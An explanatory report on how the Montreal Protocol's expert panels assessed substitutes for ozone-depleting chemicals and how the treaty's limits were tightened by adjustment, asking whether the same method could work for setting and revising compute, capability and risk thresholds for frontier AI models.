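# Expert panels for AI thresholds: what the ozone treaty's technical panels did and whether AI could use the same method

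## What did the ozone treaty control, and what is an AI threshold?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits and phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. If current policies hold, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Since 1989, standing expert panels have advised the governments that run the treaty, and those governments have tightened its limits several times.

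Lawmakers and AI companies now face a task that looks similar. They have begun to attach special duties to AI models that pass a measured threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train them, and someone has to set that threshold and adjust it as the technology changes. Whether the ozone panels' method could work for AI depends partly on what the numbers measure in each case.

### The chemicals and the 1987 limits

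The atmosphere contains so little ozone that all of it, brought down to the Earth's surface, would form a layer about three millimetres thick, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, an explainer from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and damages crops.

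Three families of chemicals matter most here. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners, pushed the contents out of spray cans, expanded plastic foam and cleaned metal and electronic parts. Halons put out fires in large computer installations, military hardware and aircraft engines. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that farmers use to kill pests and exporters use to disinfect shipments. The oceans and land ecosystems also give it off naturally.

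CFCs and halons barely break down in the lower atmosphere. They build up there until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where they release chlorine and bromine. These atoms destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom, so even small quantities of halon do a lot of damage. Methyl bromide also carries bromine, but much of it breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Some of these gases last about a century, so they keep destroying ozone long after a ban.

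Scientists identified the threat from CFCs in 1974. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits. That same year, researchers discovered the hole that opens in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Governments agreed on limits two years later, in Montreal.

The treaty's original controls were modest. The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons. Each Party (a state, or the European Community, bound by the treaty) had to hold its yearly consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, from 1992. The Parties added methyl bromide later. Similar limits applied to production,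 with some leeway so that factories could keep supplying developing countries.

After considering the experts' assessments, the Parties could cancel even the 50% step by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority also accounted for two-thirds of the Parties' total CFC consumption. Instead, they went much further than halving. By November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

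Developing countries got a separate timetable. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay each step by ten years as long as it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. Its cuts would also be measured from a later baseline, because a 1986 baseline would have penalised countries that had hardly begun to use refrigeration. The treaty still distinguishes "Article 5" countries from the rest, and the Parties aim to draw about half the members of the technology panel and its committees from Article 5 countries.

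### How the treaty counts

The limits apply to "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. It measures how much new chemical enters a country's supply in a year, whether or not anybody uses it that year. Production excludes any amount that an approved technology destroys. The current definition, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, also excludes chemicals that manufacturers use up entirely in making other chemicals. A CFC already sealed inside an imported refrigerator does not count toward consumption.

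This makes the calculation manageable, because a government can count what leaves factories and crosses borders without inspecting every air conditioner. There were few manufacturers to monitor; the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites one estimate of only 15.

A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each a weight, its ozone-depleting potential. The weight compares the ozone loss from steady emissions of a gas with the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, whose weight is 1 by definition. Scientists estimate the others with computer models of the atmosphere. For each group of chemicals, a Party then calculates:

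weighted consumption = sum of [weight × (production + imports − exports)]

Suppose that in 1986 a country consumed 600 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8. Its total is 600 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8, or 1,000 weighted tonnes. After a 50% cut, it can consume 500 weighted tonnes in any mix. It could use 500 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, use 625 tonnes of CFC-113 and no CFC-11, or halve both. If firms that clean electronics find a substitute before refrigerator makers do, the country can make most of its early cuts in cleaning.

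A country could cut one chemical to keep more of another only if both were in the same group. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10.0 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*, so each tonne counts as ten, but halons have their own total. A country therefore could not give up CFCs to keep more halon.

The formula makes a legal limit depend on a scientific estimate. If a chemical's weight changes, the amount that a country may consume also changes, even though the percentage in the treaty stays the same. The drafters expected this and marked the weights as estimates to be revised periodically. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that the Parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6.

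### Who advises and who decides

Article 6 requires the Parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels must report back within a year. The Parties endorsed the panels at their first meeting, in 1989. A merger in 1990 reduced the number of panels to three, and it has not changed since.

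The Scientific Assessment Panel tracks the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry behind it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP, studies what could replace the chemicals being phased out and how much of them people still make, use and emit. TEAP has roughly 20 members, and five technical options committees of about 20 experts each work under it. Each committee covers its own field, such as foams or fire suppression. Many of these experts have come from industry because, according to the Stimson Center, assessments of new technologies had not yet reached peer-reviewed journals.

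None of the panels can change a limit. Under TEAP's terms of reference, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, the panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It may make technical recommendations when the Parties ask for them. So TEAP can report that a substitute for a certain foam is on sale and works, but the Parties' governments vote on whether to restrict the old chemical and are responsible for the decision. In practice, the distinction between technical and policy advice can be small, since a finding that a good substitute exists removes one of the main arguments against a ban.

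A meeting in Kigali in November 2026 gives a recent example. TEAP and the science panel had presented an update on HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that the treaty now also controls, because measurements in the air did not match the emissions that countries had reported. The Parties' response was fairly mild. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision that encourages countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asks the science panel for further analysis. At the same meeting, they also reorganised one of TEAP's own committees.

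The full reviews are slow and thorough. Hundreds of authors and reviewers work on the current science assessment, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* from NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency. NOAA's timetable shows that they circulated a discussion paper in 2024 and that the finished report is due on 31 December 2026. The Parties can ask for narrower reports between full reviews.

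### Thresholds for AI models

The AI rules discussed here concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Developers train such a model by running a huge number of calculations on a large amount of data. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The model's training compute is the total number of these steps, which does not depend on how fast the computer runs.

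A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, working together at full speed, would reach it in just under 12 days.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under special rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act, in its 2024 text, treats general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out a planned model's compute before training starts, so officials can learn early which models deserve attention.

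A **capability threshold** is a level of demonstrated or expected ability at which extra tests, safeguards or limits apply. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can give someone workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy based on capability thresholds in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

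A **risk threshold** is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, that someone has decided not to accept. Older industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest thresholds such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

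Compute is easy to count but is a poor indicator of harm, while risk is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Capability falls somewhere in between. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look, and rely mainly on capability to decide when a developer must add safeguards. They would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first state how much risk is too much, then trace the ways a model could cause harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass that limit without safeguards.

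The consequences of crossing a threshold range from mild to severe. The US order required companies to notify the government, report how they protected a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and share safety test results. The EU law requires developers to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Company policies require safeguards to be ready before a model crosses a capability threshold, and sometimes require a pause. The most severe consequence is a ban. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In schemes of this type, operators whose risk falls between the two limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

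The harm from a badly chosen threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only a notification, setting it too low creates some unnecessary paperwork. If it triggers a ban, setting it too low could keep a useful and harmless model from the public, and setting it too high could let a dangerous one through.

The ozone limits cap a country's total, so every extra tonne uses up some of the allowance. The compute thresholds above instead sort models one at a time, and a developer may train any number of models above the line if it meets the duties that apply to them. The closest AI equivalent to the treaty's 50% limit is a threshold that forbids a model outright, which the compute thresholds in the EU law and the US order did not do.

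Both systems nonetheless rely on numbers that were chosen with incomplete knowledge and may later need to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to provide for changing the values and, if necessary, replacing the measure itself. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, but the capability thresholds they describe came from the companies that build the models. Under the ozone treaty, experts supply the evidence and governments set the limits, while for AI it remains an open question who should choose the thresholds and who should change them.

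## How did the panels decide that a substitute was ready?

For about ten years before the treaty, nobody outside the industry could say with much authority how far CFC use could fall. In 1979, the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each tried to estimate this, relying on surveys and interviews with industry. Rand concluded that US use could be cut by at most 25%, whatever the price, and the committee put the limit at 50%. Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone treaty, recounts this in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002) and adds that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims.

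Ten years later, the treaty's first technology panel gave a very different answer. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which summarized the panels' findings, said the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95–98% by 2000. Technology had advanced in the meantime, but Parson attributes much of the difference to how the panel worked. Its 110 experts came from 22 countries and worked in separate groups on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Each group judged specific technologies in specific uses. A refrigeration engineer, for example, had to say whether makers of home refrigerators could use something other than CFCs, by what year, and what would have to go right first, but not whether the whole world could do without CFCs.

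### From a request to a report

The Parties start the process by asking a question, usually in a decision at their annual meeting. In 1990, for example, they asked how soon it would be technically feasible to stop using methyl chloroform, a cheap solvent that damages ozone, and what that would cost. They also asked how the substitutes compared in toxicity, flammability, energy efficiency, safety and availability. In June 1991 they asked about phasing out all the controlled chemicals early, for example by 1997. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) gives the panel's answers, which came from 240 experts in 38 countries. The chairs of all three panels finished the synthesis that November, so governments had it a year before the Copenhagen meeting where they were to review the limits.

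Under the current rules, set out in the *TEAP Primer*, TEAP gives each question to one of its technical options committees. If none of them can handle it, TEAP can appoint a temporary task force, which may include outside experts. A task force normally lasts no more than a year, and the Parties must approve any extension.

The committee then meets without observers, although anyone can submit information with prior notice. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. They draft the report by consensus, and the report must reflect any minority views.

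TEAP reviews the finished report but cannot rewrite it. It may correct facts and wording if the committee's co-chairs agree, and it may attach its own comments. The report then goes to the Parties. Governments cannot edit it, whereas their representatives negotiate the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, as Parson notes. Members of the public can send comments on the final report to the committee's co-chairs, who must reply.

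These rules leave out the personal side of the work. *Ozone Connections* (2002), by the sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman, attributes much of the treaty's progress to social networks linking scientists, officials and companies. It draws on years of field work, surveys, interviews and network analysis. Parson similarly describes experts from competing firms who worked closely together, earned each other's respect, and then urged the rest of their industries to switch. Both accounts are sympathetic to the panel. Canan and Reichman are also not entirely detached observers, since they later wrote the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015) with Stephen Andersen, who had co-chaired the technology panel in 1989 and 1991.

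### Halons in fire protection

In 1986 the common view was that every use of halon was essential, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Halon and Halon Replacements*. Analysts also believed halon rarely escaped from its cylinders. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to check late that year, partly because the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire standards, planned to require a full test discharge of every new halon-1301 system.

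Firefighting caused less than 10% of halon emissions. Most of the rest came from tests, training and accidental discharges. So users could prevent most emissions before anyone had invented a replacement, and without making buildings less safe.

In its first report, in 1989, the halon committee found that no available chemical matched halons, but that many existing uses did not need them. It estimated that consumption could fall by 50–60% by 1997 if users reserved halon for essential purposes and looked after the "bank", meaning the halon already in equipment and storage. It said that cuts beyond 60–80% might force the Parties to choose between more ozone damage and a greater risk of fire.

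By 1991 the panel thought developed countries could stop halon production between 1995 and 1997. This depended on an estimate that existing stocks of halon-1301, known as the bank, might maintain installed systems for up to 45 years after production ended. They might also supply most new essential systems for up to 30 years, as long as new installations stayed below 10% of the 1986 level.

Users had also changed their minds. Hebert's *Essential Uses of Fire Protection Halons* (1991), written for an association of American fire equipment distributors, accepted that experts could separate essential uses from the rest. A British minister told Parliament that consumption had fallen by about 25% since 1986 and that most uses could already switch (Hansard, 1991). Developed countries had ended production by January 1994, according to Taylor's *Eliminating Dependency on Halons*.

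Many buildings replaced halon without using another gas. Computer manufacturers confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, contrary to what halon advertisements had claimed. Insurers agreed to offer their best rates to properties with other protection, and telephone companies bought cables that would not burn. Other users turned to inert gases, water mist or HFCs. The US military chose HFC-125 for new aircraft and HFC-227ea for new machinery spaces on ships. Recycled halon covered the remaining uses, which the National Academies put at 15–20% of the 1986 applications.

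Aircraft were among the hardest cases. In a cargo hold, the gas has to spread through tightly packed containers and may have to suppress a smouldering fire for three hours until the plane can land, without poisoning passengers. According to Taylor, a co-chair of the halon committee, an equivalent was hard to define because most specifications described the halon system itself and did not state how well it had to suppress a fire. Researchers therefore had to measure halon's performance, usually in full-scale tests, before they could say what a substitute had to match.

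Aerosol makers' success in replacing CFCs with propane and butane made this harder, because a spray can in burning luggage could now burst and cause an explosion.

### CFC-113 in electronics

Solvent uses of CFC-113 accounted for about 16% of world consumption of the controlled CFCs. The largest of these uses was in electronics, where manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with it. Before the treaty, industry generally held that cutting CFCs would be difficult, costly and dangerous. For solvents it had at least one good argument, since no single liquid could do everything CFC-113 did.

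The 1989 panel agreed that no universal substitute existed but did not think the industry needed one. Different users could switch to water-based cleaners, alcohols or terpenes (solvents made from plants). Some could adopt "no-clean" methods, which leave nothing on the circuit board that needs washing off. Several of these worked at least as well as CFC-113, and cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of most finished products. The panel concluded that every solvent use of CFC-113 could end by 2000, and that this would depend only partly on new chemicals.

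By 1991 world production of CFC-113 had fallen 41% from its 1986 level. The panel expected the first multinational companies to have stopped using it at all their plants by January 1992. Its solvents committee now thought that the developed countries already restricting these solvents could finish phasing them out between 1992 and 1994. Other developed countries, and developing countries with foreign partners, would need until sometime between 1995 and 2000.

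Partnerships mattered because knowledge was often harder to get than technology. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, joined the EPA and an industry group to help Mexican firms stop using CFC solvents. In Thailand, where solvents made up 40% of CFC use, the government set up a similar partnership with Japanese and American agencies and industry associations. Methyl chloroform was harder to phase out because it had many thousands of small users. The panel thought developed countries could do it by 1995 if industry cooperated worldwide, but might need until 2000 otherwise.

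A few uses held out much longer. One was the cleaning and bonding of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket motors.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Parson found that the panel's judgements usually proved "accurate or even somewhat conservative". The available figures mostly support this. In 1989 the panel expected halon consumption to fall by 50–60% by 1997, but developed countries had stopped making halons by 1994. The chairs acknowledged in UNEP's 1991 synthesis that the first assessment had underestimated early cuts, largely because industry and consumers had moved faster than expected. The assessment had also underestimated how quickly developing countries could switch once they had the technology.

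That is a good record, with two caveats. The 1991 verdict is the panel's assessment of its own work. More importantly, the forecasts influenced what happened. When a panel announces that an industry can switch by a certain year, firms may plan for that year and governments may write it into law. Parson regards this influence as a strength, and it probably was one. But because of it, the record is better evidence that the dates were achievable than that the panel could predict what firms would have done on their own.

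The estimates of halon stocks were less reliable. Australia and Germany both collected less halon than they had projected, and the National Academies could not tell whether the stocks had been too small from the start, had leaked away or were still with their owners. Aviation also still needs halons, although worldwide production for fire protection ended in 2010. A leaflet for halon users, *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world's existing halon resources*, cites a Montreal Protocol report's estimate that commercial aviation will need them for another 40 to 50 years. The panel seems to have been too cautious about most of the market, but its record on the last few per cent is much harder to judge.

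### When "feasible" includes a policy choice

TEAP's rule against recommending policy has changed little. An earlier version, in UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)*, did not mention technical recommendations, which TEAP may now make on request. Both versions assume that experts can separate what is possible from what governments should do.

Cost made it difficult to judge readiness on technical grounds alone. The 1991 assessment found that developed countries could virtually phase out CFCs by 1997, but that this could cost several billion dollars more than a phase-out in 2000 because owners might have to scrap or convert cooling equipment early. Engineers can say whether a converted air conditioner will work, but they have no special authority on whether several billion dollars is a reasonable price for finishing three years sooner. The panel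 handled this well by giving the date and the cost separately. A 2003 UNEP synthesis, by contrast, listed as a TEAP finding that immediate phase-out of most uses was "technically and economically feasible". Calling a phase-out economically feasible implies some view of how much users should have to pay.

A finding could also depend on how much harm from the substitutes was tolerable. The 1991 dates assumed that HCFCs, which do some damage to ozone, would prove environmentally acceptable. Whether they are acceptable is partly a scientific question, but someone also has to decide how much damage to accept.

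The halon committee went further and wrote its own criteria for which uses were essential. In 1992 the Parties called on countries importing recycled halon to apply those criteria, according to a UNEP record of the meeting. The experts therefore supplied the content of the policy, although governments still made the decision, as the formal rule required.

The panels sometimes gave policy advice openly. The 1991 synthesis states in one heading that the data did not allow a detailed comparison of costs and benefits, but that "more stringent controls are justified now than in 1989". It is hard to read that as anything but a policy recommendation. In a later UNEP report, TEAP and its solvents committee asked the Parties to encourage every maker of solid rocket motors to join an industry project on substitutes.

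The panel was more careful about fire protection. It said that the loss of halons might endanger lives and that the Parties would have to weigh this against the threat to the ozone layer. This seems the better approach. A finding that states the date, the cost, the remaining risks and the assumptions separately leaves the choice with governments, while a single verdict of "feasible" can hide all of them. Parson reports that governments did not always follow TEAP's judgements but rarely disputed them.

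### Substitutes that caused new harm

HCFCs were the main stopgap. They still destroy ozone, but less than CFCs do, because they spend less time in the atmosphere. The 1991 science assessment gave HCFC-22 a weight of 0.055 and HCFC-141b a weight of 0.11. A foam maker that replaced a tonne of CFC-11 with a tonne of HCFC-141b would therefore cut the ozone damage by 89%.

The panel knew this and recommended them anyway, to get rid of CFCs sooner. In 1989 it expected HCFCs to take over up to 30% of the CFC market and HFCs another 10%, with changes to products and processes covering the rest. By 1991 it was forecasting that the world would use 423,000 to 517,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1997, including what existing equipment already needed.

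The panel also tried to work out how long HCFCs should stay in use. If governments banned them too soon, chemical companies could not recover the cost of new plants and might never build them, and users would have to pay for two changes in quick succession. A late ban would let people keep buying equipment that needed HCFCs for decades. The panel thought a phase-out between 2010 and 2030 would leave ample time to find alternatives. The chairs estimated that limiting HCFCs would cut the excess chlorine that built up in the stratosphere over the following decades by about 10%, but would not lower the peak level.

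HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ozone-depleting weight is zero. A country could use as much HFC as it liked without adding to its total under the treaty's formula. But HFCs are greenhouse gases, as a joint report by the IPCC and TEAP explained, and the formula did not count their effect on the climate.

The panels had partly anticipated this. The 1991 assessment stated that "there is no perfect substitute" and listed ozone damage, warming, energy use and toxicity as competing concerns. It also pointed out that a refrigerator's energy efficiency could matter more to the climate than the gas inside it. The Parties brought HFCs under the treaty through the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

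In fire protection, one candidate to replace halon, sold as FM-100, had an ozone-depleting weight of 0.74. A US law of 1990 effectively ruled it out by requiring a phase-out of any substance with a weight of 0.2 or more. That limit did not rule out HFC-23, which lasts about 300 years in the air. The National Academies reported that the EPA put no restriction on using HFC-23 against fires, because factories would go on producing it as a by-product anyway. Governments discussed unexplained emissions of HFC-23 in Kigali in November 2026.

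The Parties have since set up two procedures to catch such problems earlier. Under a 1997 decision, any Party can alert the Ozone Secretariat to an unlisted substance that may deplete ozone and that companies seem likely to produce in large amounts. The science panel estimates the substance's ozone-depletion weight. If the weight is significant, TEAP reports on how widely companies use or might use the substance, and on the alternatives. The Parties must still amend the treaty to list it.

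The second procedure covers alternatives to HFCs. A decision that accompanied the Kigali Amendment requires TEAP to review them in 2022 and every five years after that, so the next review is due in 2027. TEAP has to consider whether each alternative is:

- commercially available
- technically proven
- environmentally sound
- economically viable and cost-effective
- safe to use in crowded cities, given its flammability and toxicity
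- easy to service and maintain

An alternative can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Propane, for instance, is a refrigerant with very little effect on the climate, but it burns easily. The list shows these trade-offs but doesn't specify how much weight each criterion should get.

TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) illustrates the panel's current workload. The May volume, the first of four for the year, covers new refrigerants, propellants for asthma inhalers and alternatives to methyl bromide for treating traded goods. It also evaluates a technology that Canada submitted for destroying controlled chemicals, and discusses PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that, on some definitions, includes several of the newer refrigerants. The other volumes cover HFC-23 and how much money developing countries will need from the treaty's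 fund in 2027–2029.

Halons are also still on the list. At the Parties' request, the fire suppression committee estimated how much halon the world's aircraft use and updated the projection of when halon-1301 will run out.

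## How could the limits be tightened without a new treaty?

When a panel reported that an industry could give up a chemical, nobody had to act until governments changed the limits. Changing a treaty is normally slow, because each country has to ratify the new text and any country can refuse. The Montreal Protocol therefore has a shortcut, called an adjustment, for chemicals it already lists. An adjustment binds every Party some months after a meeting adopts it, and no country has to ratify it. This is unusual in environmental law, and DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it astonishing that scholars have not written more about it.

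### The adjustment procedure

Article 2(9) of the treaty lets the Parties change the ozone-depleting weights and the size and timing of the limits on listed chemicals. They must base these changes on the panels' assessments. UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reprints the text in its original and amended forms.

Article 2(9) does not specify who may propose an adjustment, but under the rules of procedure proposals normally come from the Parties, in writing. In April 1992, for example, the European Community and other Parties proposed changes for a meeting that November, according to Hansard (1992). Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, also drafted proposals. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) records that the negotiators largely adopted a framework for HCFCs that Tolba had developed with a group of experts. The Ozone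 Secretariat must send every proposed adjustment to all Parties at least six months before the meeting, which gives governments time to consult their industries.

At the meeting, the Parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. An adjustment then needs the support of two-thirds of the Parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries that operate under Article 5 and a majority of the other Parties.

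Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. The developing countries have two-thirds of the votes, but they cannot pass anything unless at least 26 developed countries agree. If all 50 developed countries want a change, they need at least 51 developing countries to join them.

The UN Secretary-General then notifies all Parties of the decision. Six months later, the decision binds all of them, including any that voted against it. The treaty allows no reservations. A Party that cannot accept the new limit can eventually withdraw with a year's notice, but it would lose trade, because the remaining Parties must ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

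### Why new chemicals needed an amendment

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already lists. To add one, the Parties must adopt an amendment under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The distinction makes sense because a government that joined in 1987 knew that the limits on five CFCs and three halons might get stricter, but had not agreed to limits on, say, a solvent that a different industry depended on.

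Even the narrower power is controversial. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports that some analysts worry that states with few diplomats could become bound by obligations they never accepted, while others welcome a way to act without consensus.

The Parties used both methods in London in June 1990. They tightened the limits on the original CFCs and halons by adjustment, and added methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride (used mainly to make CFCs) and the remaining CFCs by amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

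This gap was typical. The adjustments the Parties agreed between 1990 and 1999 took about eight to ten months to come into force, whereas the four amendments of that period took 19 to 27 months. Even after the amendments came into force, many countries had not ratified them. By late November 2002, 164 Parties had ratified the London Amendment, but only 84 had ratified the Montreal Amendment of 1997 and 41 the Beijing Amendment of 1999.

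Countries also had to use the slower amendment procedure to add HFCs in 2016, because the treaty did not yet list them and so had no HFC limits to adjust. The decision reproduced in the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) cites the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure. The Kigali Amendment came into force at the start of 2019 for the countries that had ratified it, and those countries can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment.

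### How the schedules changed

The table shows the limits on developed countries' yearly consumption of the original five CFCs and three halons, as a percentage of the 1986 level.

| Agreed in | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989; 80% from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 100% until the end of 1994; 50% from 1995; 15% from 1997; zero from 2000 | 100% from 1992; 50% from 1995; zero from 2000, except essential uses |
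| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994; zero from 1996, except essential uses | Zero from 1994, except essential uses |

The expert panels had no part in the first limits, agreed in Montreal in 1987, because the panels did not exist yet. Governments were acting on a theoretical prediction that ozone loss would become serious if CFC use kept growing. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, and its companies expected stricter rules. DeSombre reports that DuPont, the main CFC manufacturer, and the American industry's lobby group came to support international limits during the negotiations. They did not want to face costly rules at home while foreign competitors faced none, and firms developing substitutes stood to gain customers abroad.

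**London, 1990.** By late 1989 the panels had issued their first reports. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) gives the science panel's conclusion that man-made chlorine and bromine were mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. The panel also found that winter ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 3–5.5% since 1969, which known natural causes could not explain. Even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century. Each further year of CFC emissions at the current rate would add about five years to the atmosphere's recovery time.

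These findings made a strong case for a complete phase-out, but the technology panel's findings were slightly more cautious. The panel expected that after a cut of at least 95% in CFC use by 2000, the remaining uses, mostly in old cooling equipment, would take another five to ten years to eliminate. Its experts could not agree on a date for ending halon use. Most thought a complete phase-out was possible by 2005, some expected a cut of no more than 60% within five years, and others considered any schedule premature until substitutes were available.

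The Parties chose to cut both CFCs and halons to zero by 2000, but allowed for essential uses of halons. This went further than the technology panel had on CFCs, and the halon date was five years earlier than most of the panel's halon experts had suggested.

Some of the pressure to tighten the limits predated the panels' reports. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out its CFC production. According to the minister who opened the London meeting, quoted in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), governments had already reached political agreement in Helsinki to strengthen the treaty. The Helsinki agreement came in May 1989, six months before the panels' joint synthesis. In London, many developed countries said their national programmes were well ahead of the treaty. Some had used taxes and incentives to achieve this.

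**Copenhagen, 1992.** This time the Parties chose dates very close to the technology panel's advice. Robert Watson, who chaired the panels, told the meeting that CFCs could feasibly be phased out between 1995 and 1997, and that halon production could end by 1995 or earlier if countries set up banks to manage existing stocks and agreed on rules for trading them. The phase-out was already about three years ahead of the London schedule and costing much less than the panels had estimated in 1989. The Parties settled on 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons.

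Watson also reported recent ozone losses, and Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992) attributes the faster dates mainly to this news. Ozone over Antarctica had fallen to record lows that autumn, and the hole had reached inhabited parts of Chile and Argentina for the first time. In January, ozone over northern Europe had been 20% below normal.

In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, and nine months later the Parties adopted the same deadline. The panel had shown that a date between 1995 and 1997 was realistic, but the American decision probably had more influence on the choice of 1995.

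The same meeting also amended the treaty to set the first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide. The science panel estimated that human emissions of methyl bromide might have caused 5–10% of the ozone loss of the previous 10 to 20 years, and Watson said that users could cut these emissions significantly. Governments still disagreed over whether to phase it out, freeze it or wait for more research. They settled for a freeze because farmers and exporters depended on the chemical.

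The 1992 schedule allowed developed countries to use HCFCs at 35% of their baseline from 2010, 10% from 2015 and 0.5% from 2020, according to the British government's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). In Montreal in September 2007, the Parties lowered the 2010 limit to 25%. They made a bigger change for developing countries, which had to freeze their use in 2013 instead of 2016 and end nearly all of it by 2030, ten years earlier than planned. The Parties could make these changes by adjustment because the treaty already listed HCFCs.

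The panels' influence on this change is harder to judge. The agenda UNEP published before the meeting included their 2006 synthesis, but this shows only that governments heard it. Governments also had a climate motive, since HCFCs are greenhouse gases and developing countries were using more of them every year. Money mattered too, and the Parties agreed that the treaty's fund would cover developing countries' extra costs.

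### Did the panels set the schedules?

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol requires the Parties to base adjustments on the panels' assessments, but it does not oblige them to adopt the dates or amounts in those assessments.

Parson argues that in practice the technology panel strongly influenced how fast the Parties moved, while being careful not to usurp their authority. The record mostly supports this, though the influence was uneven. The Parties stayed within the panel's range on CFCs in 1992. The panel had no agreed date for halons in 1990, and the Parties did less on methyl bromide than the experts thought possible.

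Governments also had a lot to decide within the range of what was feasible. At the London meeting, one group of observers added up the CFCs that companies could still produce before the phase-out was complete. The total was about 5.5 million tonnes under Tolba's proposals and about 2 million under the European Community's. An engineer could say that both were possible, but governments had to decide how much ozone loss to accept to save industry money.

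The panels' biggest effect was probably on which arguments a government could credibly make. After 1989, a government that opposed a phase-out had to argue that it cost too much or came too soon, because few people still believed it was impossible.

### Why a modest first limit was enough

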